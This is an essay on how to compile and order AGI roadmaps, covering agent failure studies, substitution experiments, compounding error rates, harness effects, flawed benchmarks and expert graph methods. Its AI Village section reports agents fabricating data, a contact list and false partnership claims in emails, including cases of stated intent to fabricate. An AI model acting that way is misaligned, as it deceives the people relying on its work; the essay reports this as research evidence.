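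The percentages measure symptoms, and a roadmap needs the obstacles that cause them. For example, one agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Its video tool may have been unable to make longer clips, or the agent may have lost track of the instructions or never checked the result. Mazeika and colleagues think that many failures come from agents' inability to verify their work and fix mistakes, especially in projects such as games and buildings, where checking means looking at something complex or interacting with it. This is a plausible candidate, but they base it on their reading of the evaluators' comments and don't say what share of the failures it explains.

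Some failures may also come from the harness, the software surrounding the model. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it used a graphical interface. The difference is about two projects, too few to show that one harness is better. Still, a failure list should record which harness the agents used, or readers may blame the model for problems in the harness.

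The choice of tasks also limits which obstacles can appear. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, so their test could not reveal the weakness in collaboration that Forrester sees in today's models. Each project is also independent of the others, so an agent that learned nothing from one job to the next would not score lower, although this would be a serious fault in a permanent employee.

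The AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents, fills some of these gaps. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers gave 19 models a total of 16 open-ended goals between April and December 2025, such as raising money for charity or running an online shop. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a group chat with the others. Each goal ran for 20 to 80 hours.

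Tekofsky describes individual failures but does not report what share of the failures each type made up. OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list for an event, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, mistook this for a software fault, and spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale. Several Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities.

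These cases suggest candidate obstacles more specific than "poor quality": checking a colleague's claim, telling one's own error from a broken tool, and separating invented data from real data. Among 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, the organisers found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. This count excludes falsehoods without a stated intention. For instance, o3 often made up placeholder data when it could not find real data, and later treated it as genuine.

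Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. o3 had invented resources and habitually dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, but by the end of the same nine months GPT-5.2 had done neither, and Gemini 3 Pro had persisted through setbacks that stopped its predecessor. The cause of a failure is also hard to identify, because the organisers ran only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded earlier interface errors in its notes, which may have led it to treat its next misclick as another bug. A fresh copy might not have made the same mistake. Tekofsky therefore treats the events as proof that such behaviour can happen and draws no conclusions about how often it does.

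### Deriving requirements from theory

Theorists start instead with the conditions that a general agent would face. Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) drew on discussions at a week-long workshop for *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning*. They want general-purpose agents that learn by themselves to act competently in complex environments. They assume that such an agent lives in a world too large to explore and receives more observations than it can store. They also assume that rewards are rare, that conditions change, and that the agent has a single life without resets, in which some of its choices are irreversible.

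Several requirements follow from these assumptions. An agent that sees only a tiny fraction of possible situations has to learn from few examples. If its memory is limited, it must balance new knowledge against old. If it has only one life, it must consider an action's risk as well as its average result. Schaul and colleagues list 17 specific issues. Fifteen concern the agent's design, from choosing what to learn about to using the knowledge it gains. The other two are a lack of suitable test environments and measures of success. These can hold up research as much as a missing ability can, but solving them would not by itself improve any agent.

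Some of these assumptions don't fit every general agent. The owner of a bookkeeping agent can copy it and restore it from a backup after a fatal mistake, so survival matters less than in the Barbados setting. Some issues also assume a particular method. Schaul and colleagues favour general value functions, which are predictions about how some signal will add up over time if the agent behaves in a given way. Representing an agent's questions about its future in this form is mainly a problem for people who build agents this way. The same caution applies to the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, which come from human psychology.

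In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim for their list of ten desirable properties for agents that keep learning throughout one continuing life. They think an agent might learn this way without all ten, and that having all ten would not prove that it does. They note that earlier lists in the field had five and seven entries. The increase comes from differences in scope and finer divisions, so it does not mean that the goal has moved further away.

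### One problem or several

The self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) lists seven problems that any AGI would have to solve first. The table below compares this list with three others. The matches are approximate because the lists' definitions differ.

| Problem | Cremer and Whittlestone | Schaul and colleagues | Meinert and colleagues | Kriuk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
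| Learning new things without losing old ones | Continual learning | Part of "appropriate generalization" | Stability and plasticity | Continual learning without forgetting |
| Coping with unfamiliar situations | Cross-domain generalization | Appropriate generalization | Transfer | Out-of-distribution generalization |
| Learning from little data | Efficient learning | Learning from few examples | No separate item | Learning from limited data |
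| Finding useful experience | Active learning | Exploration | Active sensing | None |
| Judging one's own certainty | Uncertainty estimation | None | Part of world modelling | Self-evaluation |
| Planning | Hierarchical decomposition | Planning with learned models | Hierarchical planning | None |

Continual learning and generalisation appear in all four lists, which makes them strong candidates. But the lists are not fully independent, since Meinert and colleagues cite the Barbados list. Independent support would have to come from observed failures, and a test made of separate projects can't show failures of continual learning. Checking one's own work stands out as an obstacle in the study of freelance projects, but only Kriuk's item on self-evaluation comes close to it in the four lists.

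Different names can also make one problem look like two. Cremer and Whittlestone say that cross-domain generalisation seems closely related to analogical reasoning, the ability to detect abstract similarities between fields. They also list continual learning separately from "learning from dynamic data", though the definitions are nearly identical: learning as new data arrives, and learning from a stream of data that keeps changing. These two may still differ in practice, since a bookkeeping agent could improve steadily as more invoices of a familiar type came in and then fail when the tax rules changed.

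The opposite mistake is to use one name for two problems. "Continual learning" covers both catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old abilities, and loss of plasticity, in which an agent gradually becomes less able to learn. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped updating itself. Such an agent would pass any test of forgetting, so if a roadmap has only one entry for continual learning, that entry might be marked as solved even though the agent no longer learns.

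Kriuk goes furthest in merging obstacles. He argues that most of his seven problems are one problem, the inability of present systems to adapt without human help. On this view, forgetting is a failure to adapt to a new task while keeping the old ones, overconfidence is a failure to adapt confidence to competence, and misunderstanding an instruction is a failure to adapt its interpretation to the context. This definition of "adapt" is so broad that it would cover almost any error. Correcting a model's overconfidence would not stop it from forgetting, so the two need separate entries. Kriuk accepts that compositional reasoning (combining known concepts in new ways) and learning from limited data do not reduce cleanly to adaptation.

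Meinert and colleagues have a better way to decide which obstacles to list separately. They keep predicting consequences, comparing them and planning as three items, rather than grouping them under "reasoning and planning", because an agent can fail at one without failing at the others and each needs different evidence. For example, a bookkeeping agent may correctly predict that a late payment will lead to a fine but wrongly treat the fine as unimportant. Another may predict and judge correctly but never schedule the payment. Meinert and colleagues do combine three requirements from an earlier list (online learning, learning without task labels, and incremental learning without a fixed training set) into one, because together these describe the conditions under which the agent learns.

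### Merging and recording the candidates

These cases suggest some rules for turning a raw collection into a usable list:

- Describe each item as something that an observer could see an agent fail to do. Set aside items for which nobody can do this, such as conscious perception.
- Merge two items only if nobody can describe an agent that has overcome one but not the other.
- If an item contains several others, as Kriuk's "autonomous adaptation" does, make it a heading.
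- List milestones, missing tests and research tools separately from missing abilities.
- Keep all the original names and definitions, so that a later editor can undo a merger.

Each entry also needs a record of who proposed it, when and with what goal in mind, along with details of the evidence. If the evidence is an expert's opinion, the record should give the expert's field and the question asked. If it is an observed failure, the record should give the model, the harness and the number of cases. If it is a derivation, the record should state the assumptions. It also helps to note whether the proposer took the item from an earlier list or has a stake in it. Kriuk, for example, reduces most problems to adaptation in a book arguing that adaptive AI is the missing stage before AGI.

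An entry for self-checking might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obstacle | The agent does not notice and correct errors in its finished work |
| Related names | Self-evaluation and metacognition (Kriuk); uncertainty estimation (Cremer and Whittlestone) |
| Proposed by | Mazeika and colleagues, 2025 |
| Goal in mind | Completing freelance projects to a professional standard |
| Evidence | Observed failures: comments from about 400 evaluations, with no share given for this cause |
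| Systems | Six agents from 2025, with more than one harness |
| Reason to keep it separate | An agent may be unsure of its work and still fail to find the error |

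## Testing whether an obstacle is a bottleneck

The entry for self-checking records that agents hand in work with uncorrected errors. It does not show how many more projects clients would accept if the agents checked their work better. A substitution experiment measures this by supplying the missing ability from outside and recording how much overall performance improves. For the freelance projects, it would have four steps:

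1. State the predicted failure. If weak self-checking limits the agents, they should be able to fix many of the errors in their drafts once someone points them out.
2. Isolate the ability. The same model does the same projects with the same harness and budget, so only the quality of the checking differs.
3. Supply the ability from outside. A human reviewer lists the errors in each draft without explaining how to fix them.
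4. Measure the overall result, which is the share of projects a client would accept rather than the number of errors fixed.

In another group of runs, the agent should get a message of the same length that only tells it to look again. Without this control, researchers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the reviewer's list or from the extra attempt.

Removing a bottleneck improves performance more than removing other obstacles does. Suppose the bookkeeping agent must remember the earlier invoices and correct its own mistakes to close a month's accounts. It remembers the invoices in 40% of months and corrects its mistakes in 80%. If the two are independent, it succeeds in 32% of months. Perfect memory would raise this to 80%, but perfect error correction would raise it only to 40%, so memory is the bottleneck.

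Researchers can also reverse the test by supplying everything except the ability they suspect. If the agent still fails, a weakness in that ability is enough to cause failure. This version is often easier to run, but it doesn't measure how much a working agent would gain from improving that ability.

### The long-horizon execution study

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used the reversed design on long tasks. Goel conceived the project and is one of its three equal first authors, but the paper does not mention his countdown, so there is no evidence that the roadmap led to the study.

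Language models can solve hard problems but fail at simple puzzles when the puzzles get longer. Some researchers took these failures as a sign that the models cannot reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected instead that the models could choose the right steps but made mistakes in carrying them out. They therefore separated planning (deciding on the steps and their order) from execution (carrying them out).

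In their task, the model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. It then receives words turn by turn and must keep a running total of their values. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. Because the task provides the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), the model only has to look up values, add them and keep track of the total.

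Sinha and colleagues ran the task 100 times on each of seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge. When the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, the models were nearly perfect at both. Accuracy fell when they had to add each number to a running total, and it fell faster when they also had to look the number up.

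The first turn is an easy baseline, because the total starts at zero and the answer is just the value in the dictionary. But accuracy on single turns kept falling long after the first turn. The growing length of the conversation may have caused this, or the models' own mistakes may have led to more mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two possible causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong.

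Both causes reduced accuracy. Even after an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy because of length over 100 turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

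The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. These models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The study does not establish why. The training may reward getting the task right over continuing a pattern, or the models may work out each turn afresh because the setup removes their earlier reasoning from the context.

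Written reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. No model tested without it could handle more than six words at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are from 2025.

The study is good evidence that execution alone can make a model fail, but weaker evidence that execution is the bottleneck for working agents. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a failed action because it lacks a better idea, which is hard to rule out from a transcript. And an agent that can run code could use a program to keep the running total. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can take over some execution, but point out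 that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a tool.

### Follow-up experiments

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to write its number in the sequence and add two integers, or report that the record's code had appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The counter, which the model increased by one each time, was never wrong in 8,000 steps. A single score would have hidden this difference.

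Serval then added ten to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. This is a small substitution experiment in which an outside memory repairs the fault completely.

Serval's findings do not replicate self-conditioning, though. The model carried one old error forward, whereas Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the previous total, so they counted only new errors. Serval's findings also come from one fairly small model.

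In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that removing an error from an agent's history can hurt when the error's effects remain outside the conversation. In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the conversation fully corrects the error. But if a bookkeeping agent has paid the wrong supplier, editing its history won't reverse the payment.

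Researchers stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had just entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, and let two other models continue. When a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, 66% of upcoming entries ended up correct, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in the grid. This lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%. Most continuations reached the 24-step limit, which may explain part of the difference.

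The same correct information therefore helped or hurt the agent's performance depending on how the agent received it. An experimenter who tries to supply memory by tidying an agent's history could see performance fall and wrongly conclude that memory does not matter.

### How small errors compound

A long task can fail without any single ability being missing. Let p be the probability that an agent gets one step right. Assume that p is the same at every step, that the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps at which overall success falls to some level s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

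pⁿ = s, so n × ln(p) = ln(s), and n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task it can manage ten times longer. On a benchmark of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, which makes progress look like it is stalling. This apparent slowdown is the illusion in Sinha and colleagues' title. A roadmap author who sees agents fail at long tasks should therefore check their reliability on single steps before listing long-range planning as an obstacle.

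The simple formula sometimes fits well. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied mistakes in carrying digits during long calculations and modelled each difficult carry as the toss of a biased coin. Adjusting only the coin's bias was often enough to match the pattern of mistakes, which suggests that in some models these errors are independent of each other.

A constant success rate fits the running-sum task less well. At 99% per turn, a model's chance of having made no errors would fall to 50% after 69 turns, but Qwen3-32B's fell that far in fewer than 15. Self-conditioning cannot explain this shortfall, because a model's past errors cannot cause its first one. Past errors matter in tasks that tolerate a few mistakes or let the agent repair them, which includes most real work.

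### When tasks differ in difficulty

Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found the 80% tasks were only a sixth to a quarter as long.

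One explanation, which Ord later adopted, is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 67% of ten-step tasks, 45% of 100-step tasks and 41% of 200-step tasks. Anyone who assumed all the tasks were equally hard would infer that the agent's success rate per step rises from about 96% early in a task to 99.9% later, although the rate stays constant within each task.

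*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind, however precisely measured, cannot rule out an error rate that rises within a task. Running each task more than once gives some of the missing information. In the invented example, two attempts at the same 100-step task both succeed 41% of the time, compared with 20% if all the tasks were equally hard.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model whose error rate clearly fell as tasks went on. In the older of two datasets, the error rates of five frontier models seemed to rise, while in the newer one the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. These results rest on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and Zhao recommends experiments that use the same task at several lengths. The running-sum experiment does this, but only for a very simple kind of work.

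### When agents correct themselves

Self-correction can let an agent complete much longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share c of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p) × (1 − c). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

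Agents repair many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered on average from 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful runs. The errors in unsuccessful runs may have been harder to repair, so this difference does not prove that better recovery would turn failures into successes. Recovering from one error seemed to help agents with later errors of the same type. They recovered from 76.0% of those, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

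Asking a model to check itself has worked less well. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its few errors were difficult. *ReFlect* (2026) had two models stop every three steps to go through a checklist. The models wrote more, but their answers were no better. Both results come from older models and may not hold for current ones.

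Another approach is to repeat each step and let the answers vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, into its individual moves. For each move, they sampled answers from a model until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

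pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 99% and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million, which gives roughly a 36% chance of completing a million moves without an error. At k = 4 the chance is 99%. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the whole puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Earlier models had rarely got beyond six disks.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Voting cannot correct a mistake that every sample makes, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers with signs of faulty reasoning, such as a wrong format. They also gave each model call only the information it needed for its own move. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped very little in the running-sum task, where all the votes were based on the same long history.

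However, Meyerson and colleagues had to define the steps in advance. Their result shows that software around a model can nearly remove execution errors when someone else has already planned the work. It does not show how an agent would divide up a task that nobody has planned.

### Perception mistaken for reasoning

An agent may fail a reasoning test because it lacks some other ability that the test requires. Khoja and Hiscott's article for AI Frontiers discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test in which the test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. Models do worse than most people on the images, but the top models outperform most people when they get text descriptions instead. The descriptions remove the need to interpret the images, so the comparison is a substitution experiment for perception. Someone who had seen only the image scores would have put abstract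 reasoning on the roadmap and perhaps started research on the wrong problem.

However, a text description can supply some of the reasoning as well as the perception. A person who writes "three black circles, then two, then one" has already picked out what matters. A stricter test would use descriptions that list every feature of each figure, relevant or not, in a fixed format. Researchers could also have the model describe the images itself and check whether its mistakes begin in those descriptions.

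Khoja and Hiscott also cite an engineer who enlarged puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but models' scores dropped sharply. This again suggests that the problem isn't purely one of reasoning. But a larger grid also makes the input longer, so the drop could come from trouble with long inputs as well as from poor perception.

### One model with two harnesses

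A low score can also come from the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move.

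OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in making its model and its own software look good, but the benchmark's organisers later found an effect in the same direction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games that are not fully public. With the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

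| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two columns together show that Astra can work out the rules of nearly all the games if it keeps its earlier thinking, so the bottleneck was memory within a game. A roadmap author who saw only the Standard score might conclude that more than a third of the games have rules that Astra cannot work out. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

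Another mistake is comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so about 55 points of the apparent improvement came with the new model and the other 37 with the change of harness.

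ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, so it considers deciding what to write down to be the missing ability. But a firm that wants an agent to do its bookkeeping can use the better harness and remove this obstacle from its list.

### Gaps created by a faulty benchmark

Some gaps come from mistakes in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The agent reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

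*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For instance, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

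The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the missing 16 points would look like a lack of programming ability. The reviewers chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362 problems.

The audit also found that some problems and official solutions had leaked into training data, which raised scores. Every frontier model tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning a parameter from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. Leaked answers may therefore have hidden some real weaknesses, so correcting only for the faulty tests, which created false ones, would not give the true gap.

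A roadmap author can look for false gaps by asking skilled people to attempt a sample of the failed tasks with only the information the agent had. If their correct solutions also fail, the test is flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

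## Putting the obstacles in order

A bottleneck test identifies what holds an agent back today. To plan several years of research, a team also needs to know how the obstacles depend on each other, because it may have to solve one before it can work usefully on another. In the bookkeeping example, error correction depends on memory, so a team that started with error correction would have no way to test its work.

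Other obstacles have alternative solutions, as memory does if either updated weights or saved notes would work. Some obstacles are unrelated, so separate teams can work on them in parallel. A numbered list represents these relationships poorly because it puts every item before or after every other, even where the order makes no difference, and it cannot mark alternatives.

### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009 the researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a meeting at the University of Tennessee to draw up a common roadmap to AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that 13 experts took part, all working mainly on human-level AI. The organisers wanted a series of milestones along an agreed path. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They considered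 the lack of a shared framework for comparing work the greatest obstacle to progress in the field.

The participants had no agreed target or starting point for the path to AGI. They adopted Nilsson's employment test as the target. Each approach to AGI assumed a different starting point, so they used the development of a child from birth.

This gave them a grid based on two theories. The vertical axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described four stages of individual ability, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the child's surroundings. This axis runs from turning speech into silent thought, through tasks that a child can do only with help, to using cultural tools such as books and calculators. The participants then placed seven scenarios on the grid.

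| Scenario | What the system must do | Level of development |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn unfamiliar games from the picture, sound and score | All levels |
| Preschool | Do a young child's activities as a robot or a virtual figure | Lower middle |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, or describe a film in words | Lower middle to high |
| Reading | Pass the reading assessments that schoolchildren take | Middle to high |
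| School | Study in a real high school class through a figure on a screen | Middle to high, with more use of tools |
| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's house | High |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Highest |

The grid implies a rough order of difficulty, judged by how old a child would have to be to handle each scenario, but Adams and colleagues drew no routes from one scenario to the next. They also listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and deliberately left them unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually started with perception and movement and came to language later. Those who built systems on formal logic found it more natural to start with language and inference, so any single order would have favoured one group.

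According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who rely on Goertzel's later account, participants in Tennessee tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own research. Self-interest may explain some of this, but each could have been right about their own design. They were trying to agree on an order before they had agreed on a design. A team that has already chosen a design can set its own order, as the company GoodAI did with its list of skills and the Alberta Plan did with its steps.

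A participant's report, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, describes a more basic problem. The participants could not tell which arrows to draw because nobody knew which pieces of intelligence were essential, or whether intelligence came from a few powerful principles or many unrelated techniques.

Adams and colleagues found a way to do some work out of order. Their school scenario allows hidden staff to recognise speech and gestures for the system and pass it the results as symbols, so a team can study classroom learning without waiting for machine vision. The method is like a substitution experiment, but is used to save time rather than to measure a gain. It has the same weakness, because the staff may do some of the thinking when they decide what to pass on.

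Leaving out the order made progress harder to measure. Adams and colleagues suggest that a system that did well on half the areas of competence, in several scenarios, would be very substantial progress, and that one that reached 90% would be close to the goal. Such a count gives every ability equal credit, regardless of how many others depend on it.

### Graphs with several routes

Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, conclude that searching for a single path was a mistake. A directed graph can include several routes, so people with rival designs can contribute to the same map without agreeing on which design is best. Gruetzemacher and Paradice's two 2019 papers consider three techniques for making such a graph.

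| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Trials for AGI that they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 15 to 20 experts and four workshop sessions | A graph of technologies, with a second layer of milestones | One development workshop |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | Experts' causal links, each with a strength, and technical or economic indicators | A weighted graph that can generate numerical forecasts | None |
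| Delphi | Repeated anonymous answers from up to 500 experts | Pooled judgments that can inform a graph | None |

They prefer scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in 2005 for organisations facing very uncertain futures. Their version takes about 16 hours:

1. **Start from the present.** Small groups list recent milestones in the main AI technologies and vote on them with stickers. They write each winner in the middle of a large sheet, with what led to it on the left and what might follow on the right.
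2. **Work from both ends.** One group asks what present technologies could lead to. Another starts from several different visions of AGI and works backwards.
3. **Join the results.** The facilitator connects the sheets with ribbon. Participants vote on the most important parts, and small groups fill gaps and break vague items into smaller ones.
4. **Add the milestones.** After a final vote on the links, participants propose and vote on observable signs that each technology has arrived.

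It helps to keep technologies and milestones in separate layers of a roadmap, because a milestone is evidence of progress but usually doesn't cause it. For example, passing a school reading test doesn't bring a coffee-making robot any closer, though the method used to pass it might.

The procedure handles rival visions better than the 2009 workshop did, but the votes could bring the old problem back. The facilitator helps the group remove unpopular items, so a route that only two of the 20 participants believe in may disappear. The map would then show which approaches were well represented in the room. One safeguard would be to keep a record of the rejected routes and the names of their supporters.

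There is little evidence yet of how well this works for AGI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice used a development workshop to refine the procedure with early-career researchers, most of whom found the experience very valuable. The diagram in their paper is a generic example with no real technologies. Their case for the technique rests mainly on its use in other fields and on the disappointing result in 2009.

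Fuzzy cognitive maps make the links numerical. In the usual version, each node has a value between 0 and 1 and each arrow has a weight. To update a node, the software multiplies the value at the start of each incoming arrow by the arrow's weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If memory has the value 0.5 and its arrow to error correction has a weight of 0.8, memory contributes 0.4 to error correction's total. The software repeats this for all the nodes, usually until the values settle. A planner can then raise memory to 1 and see what else changes.

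The numbers come largely from experts' guesses, though. And because the software adds contributions together, strength in one prerequisite can make up for weakness in another, which is also a fault of the arithmetic mean of ability scores.

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. A forceful participant has less influence than in a workshop, and people can change their minds without losing face. But experts who never meet may not notice differences in vocabulary like those in Cremer's interviews.

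### Looking for canaries

To decide which nodes in a graph deserve the most attention, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for milestones that would unlock many others. They call these "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They expect such milestones to exist partly because of the history of deep learning, where training networks with many layers arguably prepared the way for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

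Their method starts with an event of concern and has three steps. First, researchers collect milestones, ideally by interviewing experts from many fields and then surveying a wider group to check which milestones are broadly accepted. Second, the experts draw the causal links between milestones. They can each draw a graph and then merge the graphs in a guided discussion, or build one graph together and vote where they can't agree. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, but the experts can choose the stricter meaning that B is impossible without A.

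Finally, the experts pick the canaries. A node qualifies if many arrows lead from it to other prerequisites of the event, or if it is the only way to reach some highly significant milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone call the second kind of node a bottleneck, even if it isn't currently limiting any system's performance.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, the goal of matching an average adult, and took both the goal and the milestones from Cremer's interviews. They drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion they consider the method's main value, and present the graph as an illustration. The table shows part of the graph.

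| Milestone | What it should help to unlock |
|---|---|
| Separable representations | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Concept formation | Positing unobservables |
| Positing unobservables | Causal reasoning |
| Flexible memory | Continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations |

A system with separable representations can represent the parts of an input separately from the roles they play. It can tell "the firm paid the supplier" from "the supplier paid the firm", which have the same parts. Positing unobservables means using concepts for things that can't be seen, such as a person's intention. Separable representations, positing unobservables and flexible memory are all candidate canaries.

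It matters here whether an arrow means that one ability is necessary for another or merely helps with it. Language models now handle grammar and much of mathematics well. If separable representations are necessary for both, the models must already have them, and this warning sign has already appeared. If they merely help, the models may have learned grammar in another way, and an observer can't infer from their success whether flexible memory is close. Separable representations are also hard to use as a warning sign, because finding out how a system represents a sentence internally is harder than testing its grammar.

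Cremer and Whittlestone intend canaries mainly for governments and the public. Governments can't follow every line of AI research, and by the time an application is in use, it may be too late to prevent harm. In their election example, campaign bots fail because voters notice they are talking to a machine and leave. If experts found that better sentiment analysis (detecting feelings in text) would let bots hold voters' attention longer, regulators could monitor that research or restrict access to it before such bots spread. A canary for job losses could prompt officials to prepare for unemployment, and either canary could give a citizens' panel a specific development to discuss.

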